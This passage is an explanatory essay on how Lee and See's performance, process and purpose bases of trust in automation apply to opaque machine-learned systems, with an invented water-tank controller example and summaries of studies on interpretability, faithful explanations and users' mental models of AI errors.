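# Trust Based on Understanding When the Automation Is an Opaque Machine-Learned System

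## What is trust based on understanding how a system works?

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines and how to design machines for them. Automation here means technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, such as an autopilot, a ship's navigation system or a pump controller. Operators often rely on automation when it fails, or switch it off when it would have helped. Researchers in the field attribute much of both errors to trust, so they ask what a person's trust in a machine is based on.

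Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*, *Trust in automation*, argues that people base their trust in automation on what it does, how it works, and why it was built. Trust based on how a system works is hard to apply to neural networks and language models, because no user can read their workings as an engineer reads a control rule. The framework is easiest to grasp in its original setting of autopilots, pumps and plant controllers.

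### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a human or an automated system, as long as it acts on the person's behalf. The question of whether to trust a machine arises only when a person depends on it for something.

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is the behaviour of using or following the system. Lee and See take this distinction from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in whose model beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller fully and still run the plant by hand because there is no time to engage it. Another may leave the controller running mostly because he doubts his own skill at manual control. Inferring trust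 from behaviour alone would underestimate the first operator's trust and overestimate the second's.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust between colleagues as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Lee and See's scheme would class this willingness as an intention, one step closer to behaviour than the attitude they call trust. Mayer and colleagues also argue that trust takes more than predictability. Their example is a superior who always punishes people for bringing bad news. His subordinates can predict the punishment, so they don't risk telling him.

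Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and Lee and See connect it with misuse. They cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capabilities, and it leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See therefore tell designers to design for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

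(The word "distrust" has another meaning in the psychology of close relationships. Rempel, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, reserves it for a confident expectation of harm, and speaks of low trust where a person simply does not know what to expect. In the human-factors sense, a person can distrust a machine merely by rating it lower than it deserves.)

Trust can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in particular cases. Functional specificity is how much a person's trust attaches to particular functions or modes of a system instead of the system as a whole. A pilot with high functional specificity might trust an autopilot to hold altitude but doubt it in one landing mode. Laboratory studies of process control that Lee and See review provide some evidence that people can do this. In those studies, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower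 operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Lee and See use the term temporal specificity for how closely trust tracks changes over time.

### Performance, process and purpose

The three bases of trust come from a 1992 paper by Lee and Neville Moray, in which participants ran a pasteurisation system and rated their trust in it. Lee and See later adopted the bases and defined them more fully.

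Performance covers what the automation does and has done, including its reliability, its predictability, and its ability to get the operator's task done. Purpose covers why the automation exists and whether people are using it within the range its designers intended. Lee and See attribute the intentions to the designers because a machine has none, and they add that trust based on purpose often depends on whether anyone has told the operator what the designers had in mind.

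Process covers how the automation operates. Lee and See first describe it as the degree to which the algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. They then add that an operator will tend to trust automation if he can both understand its algorithms and see them as capable of achieving his goals in the current situation. Understanding a rule may lead him to conclude that the machine is wrong for the job, in which case better understanding ought to lower his trust. If a rule suits the situation but the operator doesn't know what it is, he may trust the machine for other reasons, but he has no process basis for doing so.

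Integrity is the human parallel to process, and it has the same two parts. Mayer and colleagues define it as the trustor's perception that the other party adheres to a set of principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Someone may faithfully follow the principle of profit at any cost, but a colleague who rejects that principle will not credit him with integrity. Mayer and colleagues list integrity alongside ability, the skills a person has within a specific domain, and benevolence, the extent to which the trustor believes the other wants to do him good apart from any profit motive.

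Lee and See found similar groupings in many other studies, including two that matter to the history of the idea. Shoshana Zuboff, who studied workers adapting to computerised plants, described trust in the new technology as growing from trial and error to understanding how it worked, and finally to a leap of faith. In 1985, Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna published a scale that divides trust between partners into predictability, dependability and faith.

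| Basis of trust in automation | Workers and new technology (Zuboff) | Couples (Rempel, Holmes and Zanna) | Colleagues (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: what it does | Trial-and-error experience | Predictability | Ability |
| Process: how it works | Understanding | Dependability | Integrity |
| Purpose: why it exists | Leap of faith | Faith | Benevolence |

The rows of the table match only roughly. Rempel now calls the middle level of his own scheme "reliability", a word that Lee and See put under performance. Lee and See count predictability as a feature of performance in their main text, but assign it to process when they classify a study from 1967. A more important mismatch is that dependability and integrity are judgements about a person's character, which we can form by watching how the person behaves over the years, while Zuboff's "understanding" means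 knowing how equipment operates. A machine's process basis can mean either a settled impression that the machine is consistent or knowledge of its algorithm. Lee and See allow both meanings, since they say that the process basis relies on inferences from performance and also that it refers to the algorithms and operations that govern behaviour.

Zuboff and Rempel's group each described the bases of trust as a sequence ending in faith. Bonnie Muir, another early researcher on trust in machines, expected trust in automation to develop in the same order. In her later experiment with Moray, the order was reversed, with faith mattering first, then dependability, then predictability. The operators had received a written description of what the automation was for, so they trusted its purpose highly before they had seen it run. Lee and See conclude that the bases are levels of abstraction, and that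 trust develops from whichever of them the person has information about. This seems the better interpretation, and the research on relationships gives little reason to reject it. Rempel now describes the 1985 study as seriously under-powered and its results as preliminary, and he too presents predictability, dependability and faith as levels of abstraction.

Lee and Moray's experiment offers modest evidence that people distinguish between the bases of trust. Changes in the system's performance explained more of the variation in participants' ratings of performance than in their ratings of process or purpose, while the presence or absence of a fault had its largest influence on the process rating. So the ratings did not all move together, but people who revise their view of a mechanism after noticing a fault have not necessarily understood the mechanism.

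### What knowing the rule adds: an invented example

An imaginary 100-litre tank fills at 8 litres a minute. A controller opens a drain valve when one number, the reading of a level sensor, is above 80 litres. Ana, who looks after the tank on some days, has read this rule and knows about the sensor. Ben has never seen the rule, but he has watched the tank fill from empty on 300 mornings, and each time the valve opened after ten minutes, when the tank was four-fifths full.

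On an ordinary morning, Ben predicts the valve as well as Ana does, and his trust is reasonable and well calibrated.

One morning the sensor sticks at 60 while the water keeps rising. Ana can work out that the reading will never pass 80, so the valve will stay shut and the tank, which has room for 40 more litres, will overflow in five minutes. She can also work out that a sensor stuck at 95 would hold the valve open until the tank ran empty. Ben's record contains 300 successes and no stuck sensor. He expects the valve to open at ten minutes, as it always has, and has no reason to reach for the manual control until water is on the floor.

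Now suppose that the plant installs a 500-litre tank, with a pump that delivers 20 litres a minute, and keeps the old controller. Ben's observations fit at least three rules: the valve might open at 80 litres, at four-fifths of capacity, or ten minutes after filling starts. In the old tank all three predicted the same opening every morning, so watching it for longer would not have told him which was right. In the new tank they predict openings at 80, 400 and 200 litres. Ana knows that the valve opens at 80 litres. She also knows that this makes the new tank nearly useless, because it will be less than a sixth full, so she will want someone to change the setting. She understands the rule as well as she ever did but no longer thinks it suits the situation, and that judgment is the second half of the process basis.

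Ana can be wrong as well. If the sensor measures depth and converts it to litres using the shape of the old tank, then in a new tank of the same height and five times the floor area it will read 80 when the tank holds 400 litres. The valve will open at four-fifths of capacity after all, and nothing in the rule she read explains why. Her understanding supports predictions only about the parts of the process she knows, and she did not know how the sensor worked.

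Operators do respond to this kind of knowledge. Lee and See report experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large fault with a constant error. They also report that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and that trust can grow despite a systematic fault once operators have a way of handling it. This evidence suggests that how much trust operators lose because of a fault depends a good deal on whether they can foresee its effect on the output.

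### Inferences from one basis to another

Besides counting mornings, Ben will probably form a theory of how the controller works from what he has seen. Lee and See hold that people do this routinely. People can infer the mechanism from observed performance, and the designer's intent from the mechanism. Ana, for example, may infer from a threshold of 80 litres in a 100-litre tank that the designer wanted to prevent overflow and left a margin of 20 litres. People who know the designer's intent can also guess at the mechanism, and those who understand the mechanism can estimate performance in conditions that nobody has tried.

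Any of these inferences can be wrong. If Ben reads on the box that the controller prevents overflow, he may infer that it will protect any tank, but it won't protect one that holds 70 litres, where the reading can never reach the threshold. Lee and See claim that designs that make such inferences easier should lead to more appropriate trust, though they don't assume the inferences are sound. They also claim that trust suffers when what people infer doesn't match what they observe, which they call poor correspondence, or when the bases of trust contradict one another, which they call poor coherence, as when a manager's professed intentions don't fit his actions. A person whose trust has several bases can therefore check each against the others, whereas trust with a single basis tends to be fragile.

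Trust based on understanding does not require operators to understand their machines completely. According to the abstract of *Trust in automation* (2004), trust guides reliance when complexity and unanticipated situations make a complete understanding impractical. Lee and See draw on older literature on organisations, in which trust takes the place of supervision where nobody can watch everything, and they give trust the same role with machines. An operator who understood a system completely and could foresee every situation would hardly need trust.

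They ask for only partial understanding. They advise designers to simplify the algorithms where possible, train operators in the mechanisms that govern the automation's behaviour, and show intermediate results in a form operators can understand. For the tank, displaying the sensor reading next to the number 80 would accomplish most of this. Ben could then see the reading stay at 60 while the water rose, and could reach for the valve without knowing anything about the controller's circuits.

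## What can be known about how a neural network works?

Ana could predict what a stuck sensor would do because an engineer had chosen the valve's rule and written it down. Nobody writes down the rule that a neural network follows. A network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which engineers set by running a correction procedure over many examples.

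### How training produces a procedure that nobody wrote

An early kind of network, the perceptron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and returns 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Ana's old controller amounts to a perceptron with one input, a weight of 1 and a threshold of 80. Current networks connect many similar units in layers, with the outputs of one layer becoming the inputs of the next. The largest have many billions of weights.

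Engineers first choose the architecture, which is the number of units and how they are connected. The weights start as random numbers. The engineers then feed in examples for which they already have the desired output, and a formula measures how far the network's output is from it. The training program uses calculus to work out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower this error, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with further examples, often millions of times. For a language model, the desired output is the next word or word fragment in a passage of text, and developers usually then train the model further on people's ratings and other feedback.

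The designers know the architecture, the data, the error formula and the correction procedure, and they can print out every weight. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms. One is the learning algorithm, which people wrote, and the other is the decision procedure that learning produces. Knowing the learning algorithm does not reveal the decision procedure.

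Suppose the plant's supplier replaces the 80-litre rule with a network that it has trained on the plant's operating logs. While the tank fills, the logs record the level reading, the minutes since filling began, and whether the valve is open. To keep the arithmetic visible, let the network have a single unit, which opens the valve when

(*a* × level) + (*b* × minutes) reaches 80.

In the logs, the tank fills at 8 litres a minute every morning, so the level in litres is always 8 times the number of minutes. The valve will open at ten minutes, as it should, whenever 8*a* + *b* = 8. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy that equation, and all of them fit the logs equally well.

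| *a* (weight on level) | *b* (weight on minutes) | Ordinary morning | Sensor stuck at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Opens at 10 minutes | Never opens, and the tank overflows |
| 0 | 8 | Opens at 10 minutes | Opens at 10 minutes |
| 0.5 | 4 | Opens at 10 minutes | Opens at 12.5 minutes, with the tank full to the brim |

The pair that training settles on depends on details such as the random starting weights. More logs of ordinary mornings would not change this, just as watching for more mornings would not have helped Ben.

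If a network has only two weights, Ana can read them and do the sum herself. A real controller might take forty readings and pass them through thousands of units. Creel grants that someone with the weights and the input could trace every unit's response, at least in a smaller network, and work out the output for that one case. In all but the smallest networks, though, it would be hard to predict the output without tracing each step, or to say how much each unit contributed.

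Ana can therefore no longer tell in advance which readings will cause trouble. She has also lost the second half of the process basis, because she can't judge whether a rule suits the new tank if she doesn't know the rule. She can still experiment, for example by feeding the network a constant level reading of 60. That would show her how the network responds to a sensor stuck at 60, but she has to think of the fault first, and the result wouldn't tell her how the network responds to a sensor that drifts.

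She can also check what went into the training. Frame, Coulthard and colleagues (2024), in *Whether to trust*, built a sleep-improvement system on this idea and piloted it for three months with ten healthy adults. Participants inspected charts of their own caffeine, light and temperature data until they were satisfied that the data were accurate, and they set the system's objective, such as longer sleep or more deep sleep. The system then ran a learned model alongside rules approved by sleep experts and showed users where the recommendations differed. Frame and colleagues hold that users can readily trust the areas of agreement. The valve table suggests caution, because all three pairs of weights agree with the written rule on every ordinary morning, but two of them do so for a different reason. Disagreement is more informative because it shows the user where the learned model departs from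 expert practice, though not why.

### Kinds of opacity

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms at the scale where they become useful. If the supplier keeps the valve network secret, a contract or law might compel its release. If Ana can't read code, she can learn, or the plant can hire someone who can. But an engineer with all the weights and the relevant training would still face the third problem, which Burrell attributes to a mismatch between high-dimensional mathematical optimisation and the way people reason and interpret.

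Creel's example from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, isolates that third problem. The collider's detectors register 600 million particle collisions each second, of which only 100 are kept, and physicists considered using deep networks to help choose them. The physicists had the network and plenty of expertise, but they still could not have reconstructed why it kept one collision and discarded another, a prospect some of them called a nightmare.

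Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to accept the result. It is *essentially* opaque to someone whose nature makes it impossible to know them all. Even the old controller was epistemically opaque to Ana when the plant installed the new tank, because she didn't know how the sensor converted depth into litres. She could have found out, so the opacity was not essential.

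Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. Creel objects to the emphasis on speed. Even a trivial calculation runs too fast to watch, but anyone can read the log afterwards. Size is a more serious obstacle. Checking a computer-aided proof with thousands of cases by hand could take more than a lifetime, and a person who somehow finished might still not see how the steps combine to give the result. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from people's limitations, in which case greater skill would not remove it.

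Creel's own scheme sorts opacity by what a person might know about the computation:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm that the system as a whole carries out. Ana had this when she read the valve rule.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Noticing that the sensor has stuck this morning is a case of it. Creel's own case is a balloon-borne telescope in which cosmic rays flip bits of stored data, a fault that nobody would find by studying the algorithm.

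She argues that a person can have any of these without the others. This matters for a trained network because its engineers can read all of the code and log every number in a run, yet still lack functional transparency for the procedure it has learned. If a supplier publishes the network's weights, they are no longer secret, but Ana's question remains unanswered. Interpretability research tries to recover the missing knowledge by studying a network's internal activations and weights.

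### What people can inspect around a language model

A language model usually runs inside ordinary software that can keep records. Products differ in how much of these records they show users, but in principle a person can inspect all of the following.

| Part | What it reveals | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | Which passages entered the model's input | Whether those passages affected the answer |
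| Tool calls | Which search engine, database or other program the model invoked, with what request and what result | Why the model issued that request, and how the result shaped the answer |
| Executed code | The exact procedure behind a computed result | Why the model wrote that code and not some other |
| Instructions | The standing text that the developer places ahead of the user's question | How closely the model's behaviour follows it |
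| Knowledge cutoff | The date at which the training data end | What the model learned from the data before that date |
| Random sampling | That the software draws each word from a set of probabilities, so the same question can get different answers | Why the model assigned those probabilities |

Executed code comes closest to Ana's rule. Suppose a user asks for the average of a column of sales figures, and the model writes a short program that skips any row with a missing value. A user who reads the program knows how the machine produced the number and can foresee that if half of next month's rows are blank, the average will describe only the other half. The knowledge cutoff gives a cruder understanding of the process, but it still lets a user expect trouble with recent events if the model has no search tool. Retrieved documents reveal less than they seem to, because a relevant page in the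 input may have had no influence on the answer. To find out, a user has to change a figure on the page, run the question again several times (because sampling is random), and see whether the answers change with it.

Other evidence supports a model's output without showing how the model produced it. A model can write a mathematical proof in a formal language, and a separate program can check each step. If the checker accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if the model found the proof by luck. The user should still make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. An accepted proof doesn't show how the model found it or whether the model will find the next one. Similarly, Ana could measure the water in her tank with a dipstick, whatever the controller is doing.

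The reasons an AI agent gives for its actions are harder to assess. (An agent here is a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools.) Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, imagines an agent that reports resolving a conflict between two versions of some code by keeping the newer one. That report alone might be a true account or a superficial one that discourages further questions. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a part of the system that no longer exists, a third party can test this reason, because it implies a condition under which the agent should have kept the older version.

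Lumbroso calls a reason legible if another person can read it, contestable if it comes with what would overturn it, and verifiable if someone can check it against what the agent does. He describes having AI systems build a mobile application in a programming language he didn't know. He could verify that each function worked, but he could only read and challenge their reasons for building it as they did. He proposes scoring an agent's records by whether a second reader can use them to predict what the agent will do when something changes. He does not claim that such records recover what the model computed. His cases come from his own projects, and he presents them as illustrations, not controlled evidence.

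### Three tests for real process information

Real process information accurately describes the computation, is understood by the person relying on it, and lets that person predict the system's behaviour in new cases. Statements about Ana's network can fail any of these conditions. A printout of several thousand weights is accurate, but she can't understand it. "The supplier trained this controller on your operating logs" is true and easy to understand, but it doesn't help her predict what the network will do when a sensor sticks. If the network's weights are 0.5 and 4, "it opens after ten minutes" is easy to understand and correctly predicts every ordinary morning, but it is a false description of the computation.

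Researchers call an explanation of a model faithful if it is true to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that he takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge acts on it with confidence. People cannot detect unfaithfulness by looking at the explanation because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need an explanation.

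Better decisions do not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that highlights the words supposedly responsible for each output. When the output is correct, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to distrust the outputs with highlighted commas, and their decisions improve, although every explanation they saw was false. Such a system is useful in the way that a warning light is useful. (Real methods of this type, which score each part of the input for its share in the output, raise their own difficulties.)

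Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular task or range of inputs, and to say when it is faithful enough for practical use. They do not ask for perfect faithfulness, because an explanation that a person can understand is an approximation of the computation, which loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Ana's knowledge of the written rule was also approximate, since it left out the sensor's conversion.

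The other two tests draw on work on *simulatability*, a person's ability to work out what a model will do. Zachary Lipton, whom Creel quotes, calls a model simulatable if a human can use the input and the parameters to step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Creel replies that following one path through a program does not make the whole program transparent, since that path might end immediately with an error message. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed a more direct measure, forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe. People receive an input and an explanation and must predict the model's decision without access to the model.

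Ben would pass a forward simulation test on any ordinary morning with no explanation, so passing does not by itself show that someone has real process information. The experimenter should compare people who have the explanation with people who have only seen the same past cases, and should test them on new cases where rival accounts of the system predict different things, such as a stuck sensor. The results will also depend on who takes part. Opacity is relative to a person in Humphreys's definition, and so is the value of an explanation. One that lets the supplier's engineer predict the valve may not help Ana predict it.

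### How much understanding is enough?

Ana doesn't need to understand most of what the network computes, as long as she knows when to use the manual valve. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this narrower kind of knowledge in *Beyond Accuracy*. They call the division between the inputs a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary, and a person's picture of that boundary is a mental model. In their game, an AI system named Marvin advised workers on whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and pressing a button that computed the right answer earned nothing. At those rates, accepting pays only if the advice is more than 80% likely to be right. The experimenters generated the correct answers at random, so workers couldn't judge the objects for themselves and could profit only by learning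 where Marvin failed.

On average, the workers did learn which objects Marvin got wrong. One worker's Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and worked out that colour was irrelevant only after several more mistakes. Workers scored better when a single condition described the errors than when two separate conditions did, and scores generally fell when the objects had more visible features. Bansal and colleagues also report that people learned the boundary more easily when the errors followed their condition without exception. Each experimental condition had only 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, which may also have removed people who tried to learn the boundary and couldn't.

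Outside such games, people often form no mental model at all. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) reports a study in which an AI assistant helped users judge from videos whether blood vessels were flowing or stalled. Afterwards, 72% said they did not know, or were unsure whether they knew, what types of errors the assistant made. The researchers had tuned some versions of the assistant to make one type of error more often than the other. Of the 33 people in the results who used one of those versions, 21 said it made both types equally often.

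Users who do know the conditions for failure can do more than accept or reject advice. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which researchers planted faults in AI players of a strategy game. One AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Participants who understood a fault like this could move their own units to draw the enemy out of that quadrant and keep the AI attacking. Ana did something similar with the written rule. However, planted faults are much tidier than the errors that arise from training, and the study doesn't show that people could discover such conditions in an ordinary network.

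Users don't have to discover the errors on their own. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers, who learn through testing what their system has learned, give users short descriptions of how it performs on particular groups of cases. Such a description may be enough for a user to decide when to override the system on familiar cases. It provides detailed knowledge of performance, which Lee and See's functional specificity covers, but doesn't describe the computation. A worker who knows that Marvin fails on small circles can't tell whether it will fail on a small oval, because she doesn't know what about small circles causes the errors.

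Even this limited knowledge is hard to acquire about language models, because people can ask them almost anything and success on one kind of question is a poor guide to success on another. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) examines how people judge a model's abilities from the answers they have seen, and gives examples of wrong judgments. Earlier models could summarise a technical report but sometimes failed to count the letters in a common word, which anyone able to write such a summary could do. Researchers call this unevenness the jagged frontier.

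It is not clear that people respond to jaggedness itself. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for chances to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents for a success. Average bids fell from 27 cents to 24 to 21 as the number of failures rose. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more than failures on complex ones, because failing at simple tasks makes a tool harder to predict. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that reliance depends on how clearly users perceive where the tool fails, and both patterns in the experiment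 were easy to notice. Participants may instead have mostly counted errors and paid little attention to what sort they were.

What users learn this way can also go out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that developers should keep updates compatible with users' expectations, since an update that makes a system more accurate overall may introduce errors on cases that users have learned to leave to it. If an engineer changed the threshold in the old controller, Ana could read the new number, but after the supplier retrains the network, she can only find out which of her expectations still hold by testing them again.

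## What does the framework predict when people cannot understand the process?

Once the supplier has replaced the 80-litre rule with a trained network, Ana is in the position Ben was always in. She knows the controller's record and what it is for, but she can't say how it works. Lee and See wrote about autopilots, pumps and navigation systems, so any prediction about Ana has to come from their general remarks on people who lack information about the process.

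Those remarks do not imply that she will stop trusting the controller, since people develop trust from whatever information they have. But her trust should collapse more easily and match the controller's strengths and weaknesses less closely, because one basis for it is missing. She will probably imagine how the controller works and rely more on its reputation and appearance. She may also come to have faith in it without ever understanding it.

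All of this presupposes that process is a separate basis of trust, and not just part of a general good opinion of the machine.

### Can researchers measure process-based trust separately?

Researchers usually measure trust in automation with questionnaires. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a widely used one in 2000, with twelve items derived from the words people associate with trust and distrust. In 2017, Chancey and colleagues adapted an older questionnaire about trust in computers to fit Lee and See's scheme. They used its items on reliability to measure the performance basis of trust, its items on understandability to measure the process basis, and its items on faith to measure the purpose basis.

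Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared the Chancey and Jian scales in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*. They pooled answers from 129 undergraduates in four experiments with a simple flight simulator, where an imperfect alarm system helped participants watch the engine gauges. Answers on the Chancey scale fell into three clusters that matched performance, process and purpose. The Jian scale yielded separate trust and distrust scores. Its trust score predicted all three Chancey scores, with small to medium effects, but its distrust score predicted none. Researchers who use only the Jian scale to study an opaque system therefore can't tell whether opacity has lowered process-based trust in particular.

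The Chancey scale has its own weakness, because its process items measure whether people feel they understand the system. In one of the four experiments, participants had to steer with a joystick while using an alarm that was 70% reliable. When the steering got harder, they rated the alarm lower on performance and process, but not on purpose, even though they had learned nothing new about how it worked. They may have felt less sure that they understood the alarm because they were busier. The three ratings are therefore distinct, but a process rating can change without any new information about the process.

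A better test is to give people different information and see which ratings change. In *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality* (Oduor, 2006), 90 students each played the mayor of a simulated San Francisco and tried to improve the city's health. An automated adviser suggested actions such as adding a building or changing a tax rate. Some students also saw the adviser's algorithm as text, some saw it as a diagram with a short written suggestion, and some saw only the suggestion. For half of the students, each suggestion had a 75% chance of being good, and for the others a 25% chance. Everyone had first practised with an adviser that was always right, so most ratings fell once the real session began.

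On a five-point scale, perceived reliability fell by 0.64 points among students with the poor adviser and by 0.34 among those with the better one. Perceived understandability depended instead on the algorithm display. It fell by 0.49 points with no algorithm, 0.40 with the diagram and only 0.05 with the text. Neither kind of information had a detectable effect on faith. Under the labels Chancey later gave these items, performance information affected the performance rating, and process information affected the process rating if people could understand it. The display also changed a rating of personal attachment, but it had little effect on perceived reliability, competence or faith. The results therefore don't support the general claim in the dissertation's abstract that showing the algorithm had a direct effect on trust. Oduor did not test whether the students who read the algorithm could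 predict the adviser any better.

Process may matter more to trust in real jobs than in the laboratory. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Understanding Is Key* (2018), observed experienced railway signallers for 90 minutes at a time in four signalling centres and compared their activities with their answers to a trust questionnaire. Laboratory studies tend to find that reliability and competence matter most to trust, but understanding was the strongest dimension among the signallers. The study was observational, so it may be that signallers who trust the automation take more trouble to understand it. But if the result is typical of skilled work, replacing a system that operators understand with one that nobody understands removes the most important part of their trust.

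### Does trust break more easily?

Lee and See draw on research on organisations and couples for the claim that trust with a single basis is fragile. The same might hold for machines. If Ana knows the valve's rule and finds a stuck sensor, she can blame the sensor and go on trusting the rule on mornings when the sensor works. If she knows only the valve's record, she learns from a flood that something is wrong but can't tell how far the trouble extends. This would fit the finding that trust can grow despite a systematic fault once operators have a way of handling it.

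Losing trust after a flood may be sensible, however. Fragility is a fault only if people abandon a machine that is still better than the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied this situation by having people choose between a statistical forecasting algorithm and a human forecaster. Participants who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. This result fits the prediction for people whose only evidence is a track record, but it doesn't test the prediction, because the experimenters varied whether people saw the algorithm perform, not what they knew about how it worked.

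*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) came closer. In three studies, students at Cameron University looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with the help of an automated aid. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. Students given the explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more.

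A little process information made trust more durable, even when the trust was unwarranted. Knowing why an aid sometimes errs doesn't tell people how often it errs, and an expected error may seem less serious. The explanation may well have been true and the students understood it, but it evidently fell short of real process information because it did not help them enough to predict when the aid would fail.

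Oduor's results weakly support the same conclusion. Among students who saw no algorithm, perceived reliability fell by 0.85 points with the poor adviser and 0.48 with the better one. Among those who read the algorithm as text, it fell by 0.52 and 0.24. With only 15 students in each group, the effect of the display was not statistically significant.

Trust may also recover slowly after a fault. Lee and See report that a fault affects trust most strongly at first and then less and less for some time, and that in one experiment trust did not fully recover when the automation became reliable again. They suggest that operators who have switched to manual control can no longer see what the automation would have done. Similarly, someone who stops using a language model for a task after two bad answers might never notice that a later version can do it. But none of these experiments used a language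 model. Anthis and colleagues found that bids for an AI drawing tool fell with each additional failure, but they did not vary what people knew about how the tool worked, so their study did not test the claim that such knowledge would reduce the drop.

### Does trust fit particular functions less well?

In the process-control experiments, a fault in one controller did not reduce operators' trust in the others. The controllers ran separate pieces of equipment, so operators could easily tell them apart. A language model answers questions about tax law, arithmetic and grammar in the same text box, and users have to work out where one ability ends and another begins.

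Lee and See suggest that people may need information about each function of a machine before their trust can fit each one separately, but the information doesn't have to be about the process. In a study they cite, air traffic controllers' trust became more appropriate after they learned in training which situations made a decision aid unreliable. Pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft movements was only partly reliable divided their attention better between the prediction and the raw data. This kind of knowledge covers only situations that somebody has already tested. In other situations, people have to generalise, and if they don't know the process, they must generalise from something else.

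*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) contains the most direct evidence on how people predict what an opaque model will do. Vafa and colleagues collected about 19,000 examples, with questions from 79 tasks, in which people saw whether a language model had answered one question correctly and then judged how it would do on another. People's judgments were consistent enough for software to predict, but they did not match the models' actual performance. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions that people chose to give them.

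People treat a model's success at a difficult question as a sign that it can answer easier ones. They are cautious with a weaker model, but because of this inference they hand over more questions to a more impressive one, including questions it gets wrong.

This calls for a small amendment to the prediction. People somewhat consistently trust a language model more for some functions than for others, but their distinctions fit human abilities better than a network's. This is still poor functional specificity, because confident trust in the wrong functions reflects the functions' capabilities no better than trust that makes no distinctions.

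### What process do people imagine?

If people infer how a machine works from what they see it do, they should have beliefs about its mechanism even when they can't inspect it. Yamani and colleagues describe a hint of this in Chancey's earlier work with alarms. False alarms made people less likely to act on the alarm, and a statistical analysis traced the effect from performance ratings through process ratings to purpose ratings. This order is what we would expect if people reason from what a machine does to how it works and then to why it exists. However, the analysis can show only that the ratings are consistent with this order, not that people formed their beliefs in this order.

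*What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (Inie, 2024) surveyed more than 450 people from over 30 countries in late 2023. Each respondent read short pitches for eight pairs of fictional systems, chose the one in each pair they would trust more, and could explain why. Respondents could not know how the systems performed, and the pitches gave little information about how they were built. Even so, in about 3,000 written answers, many respondents reasoned confidently about how the systems worked.

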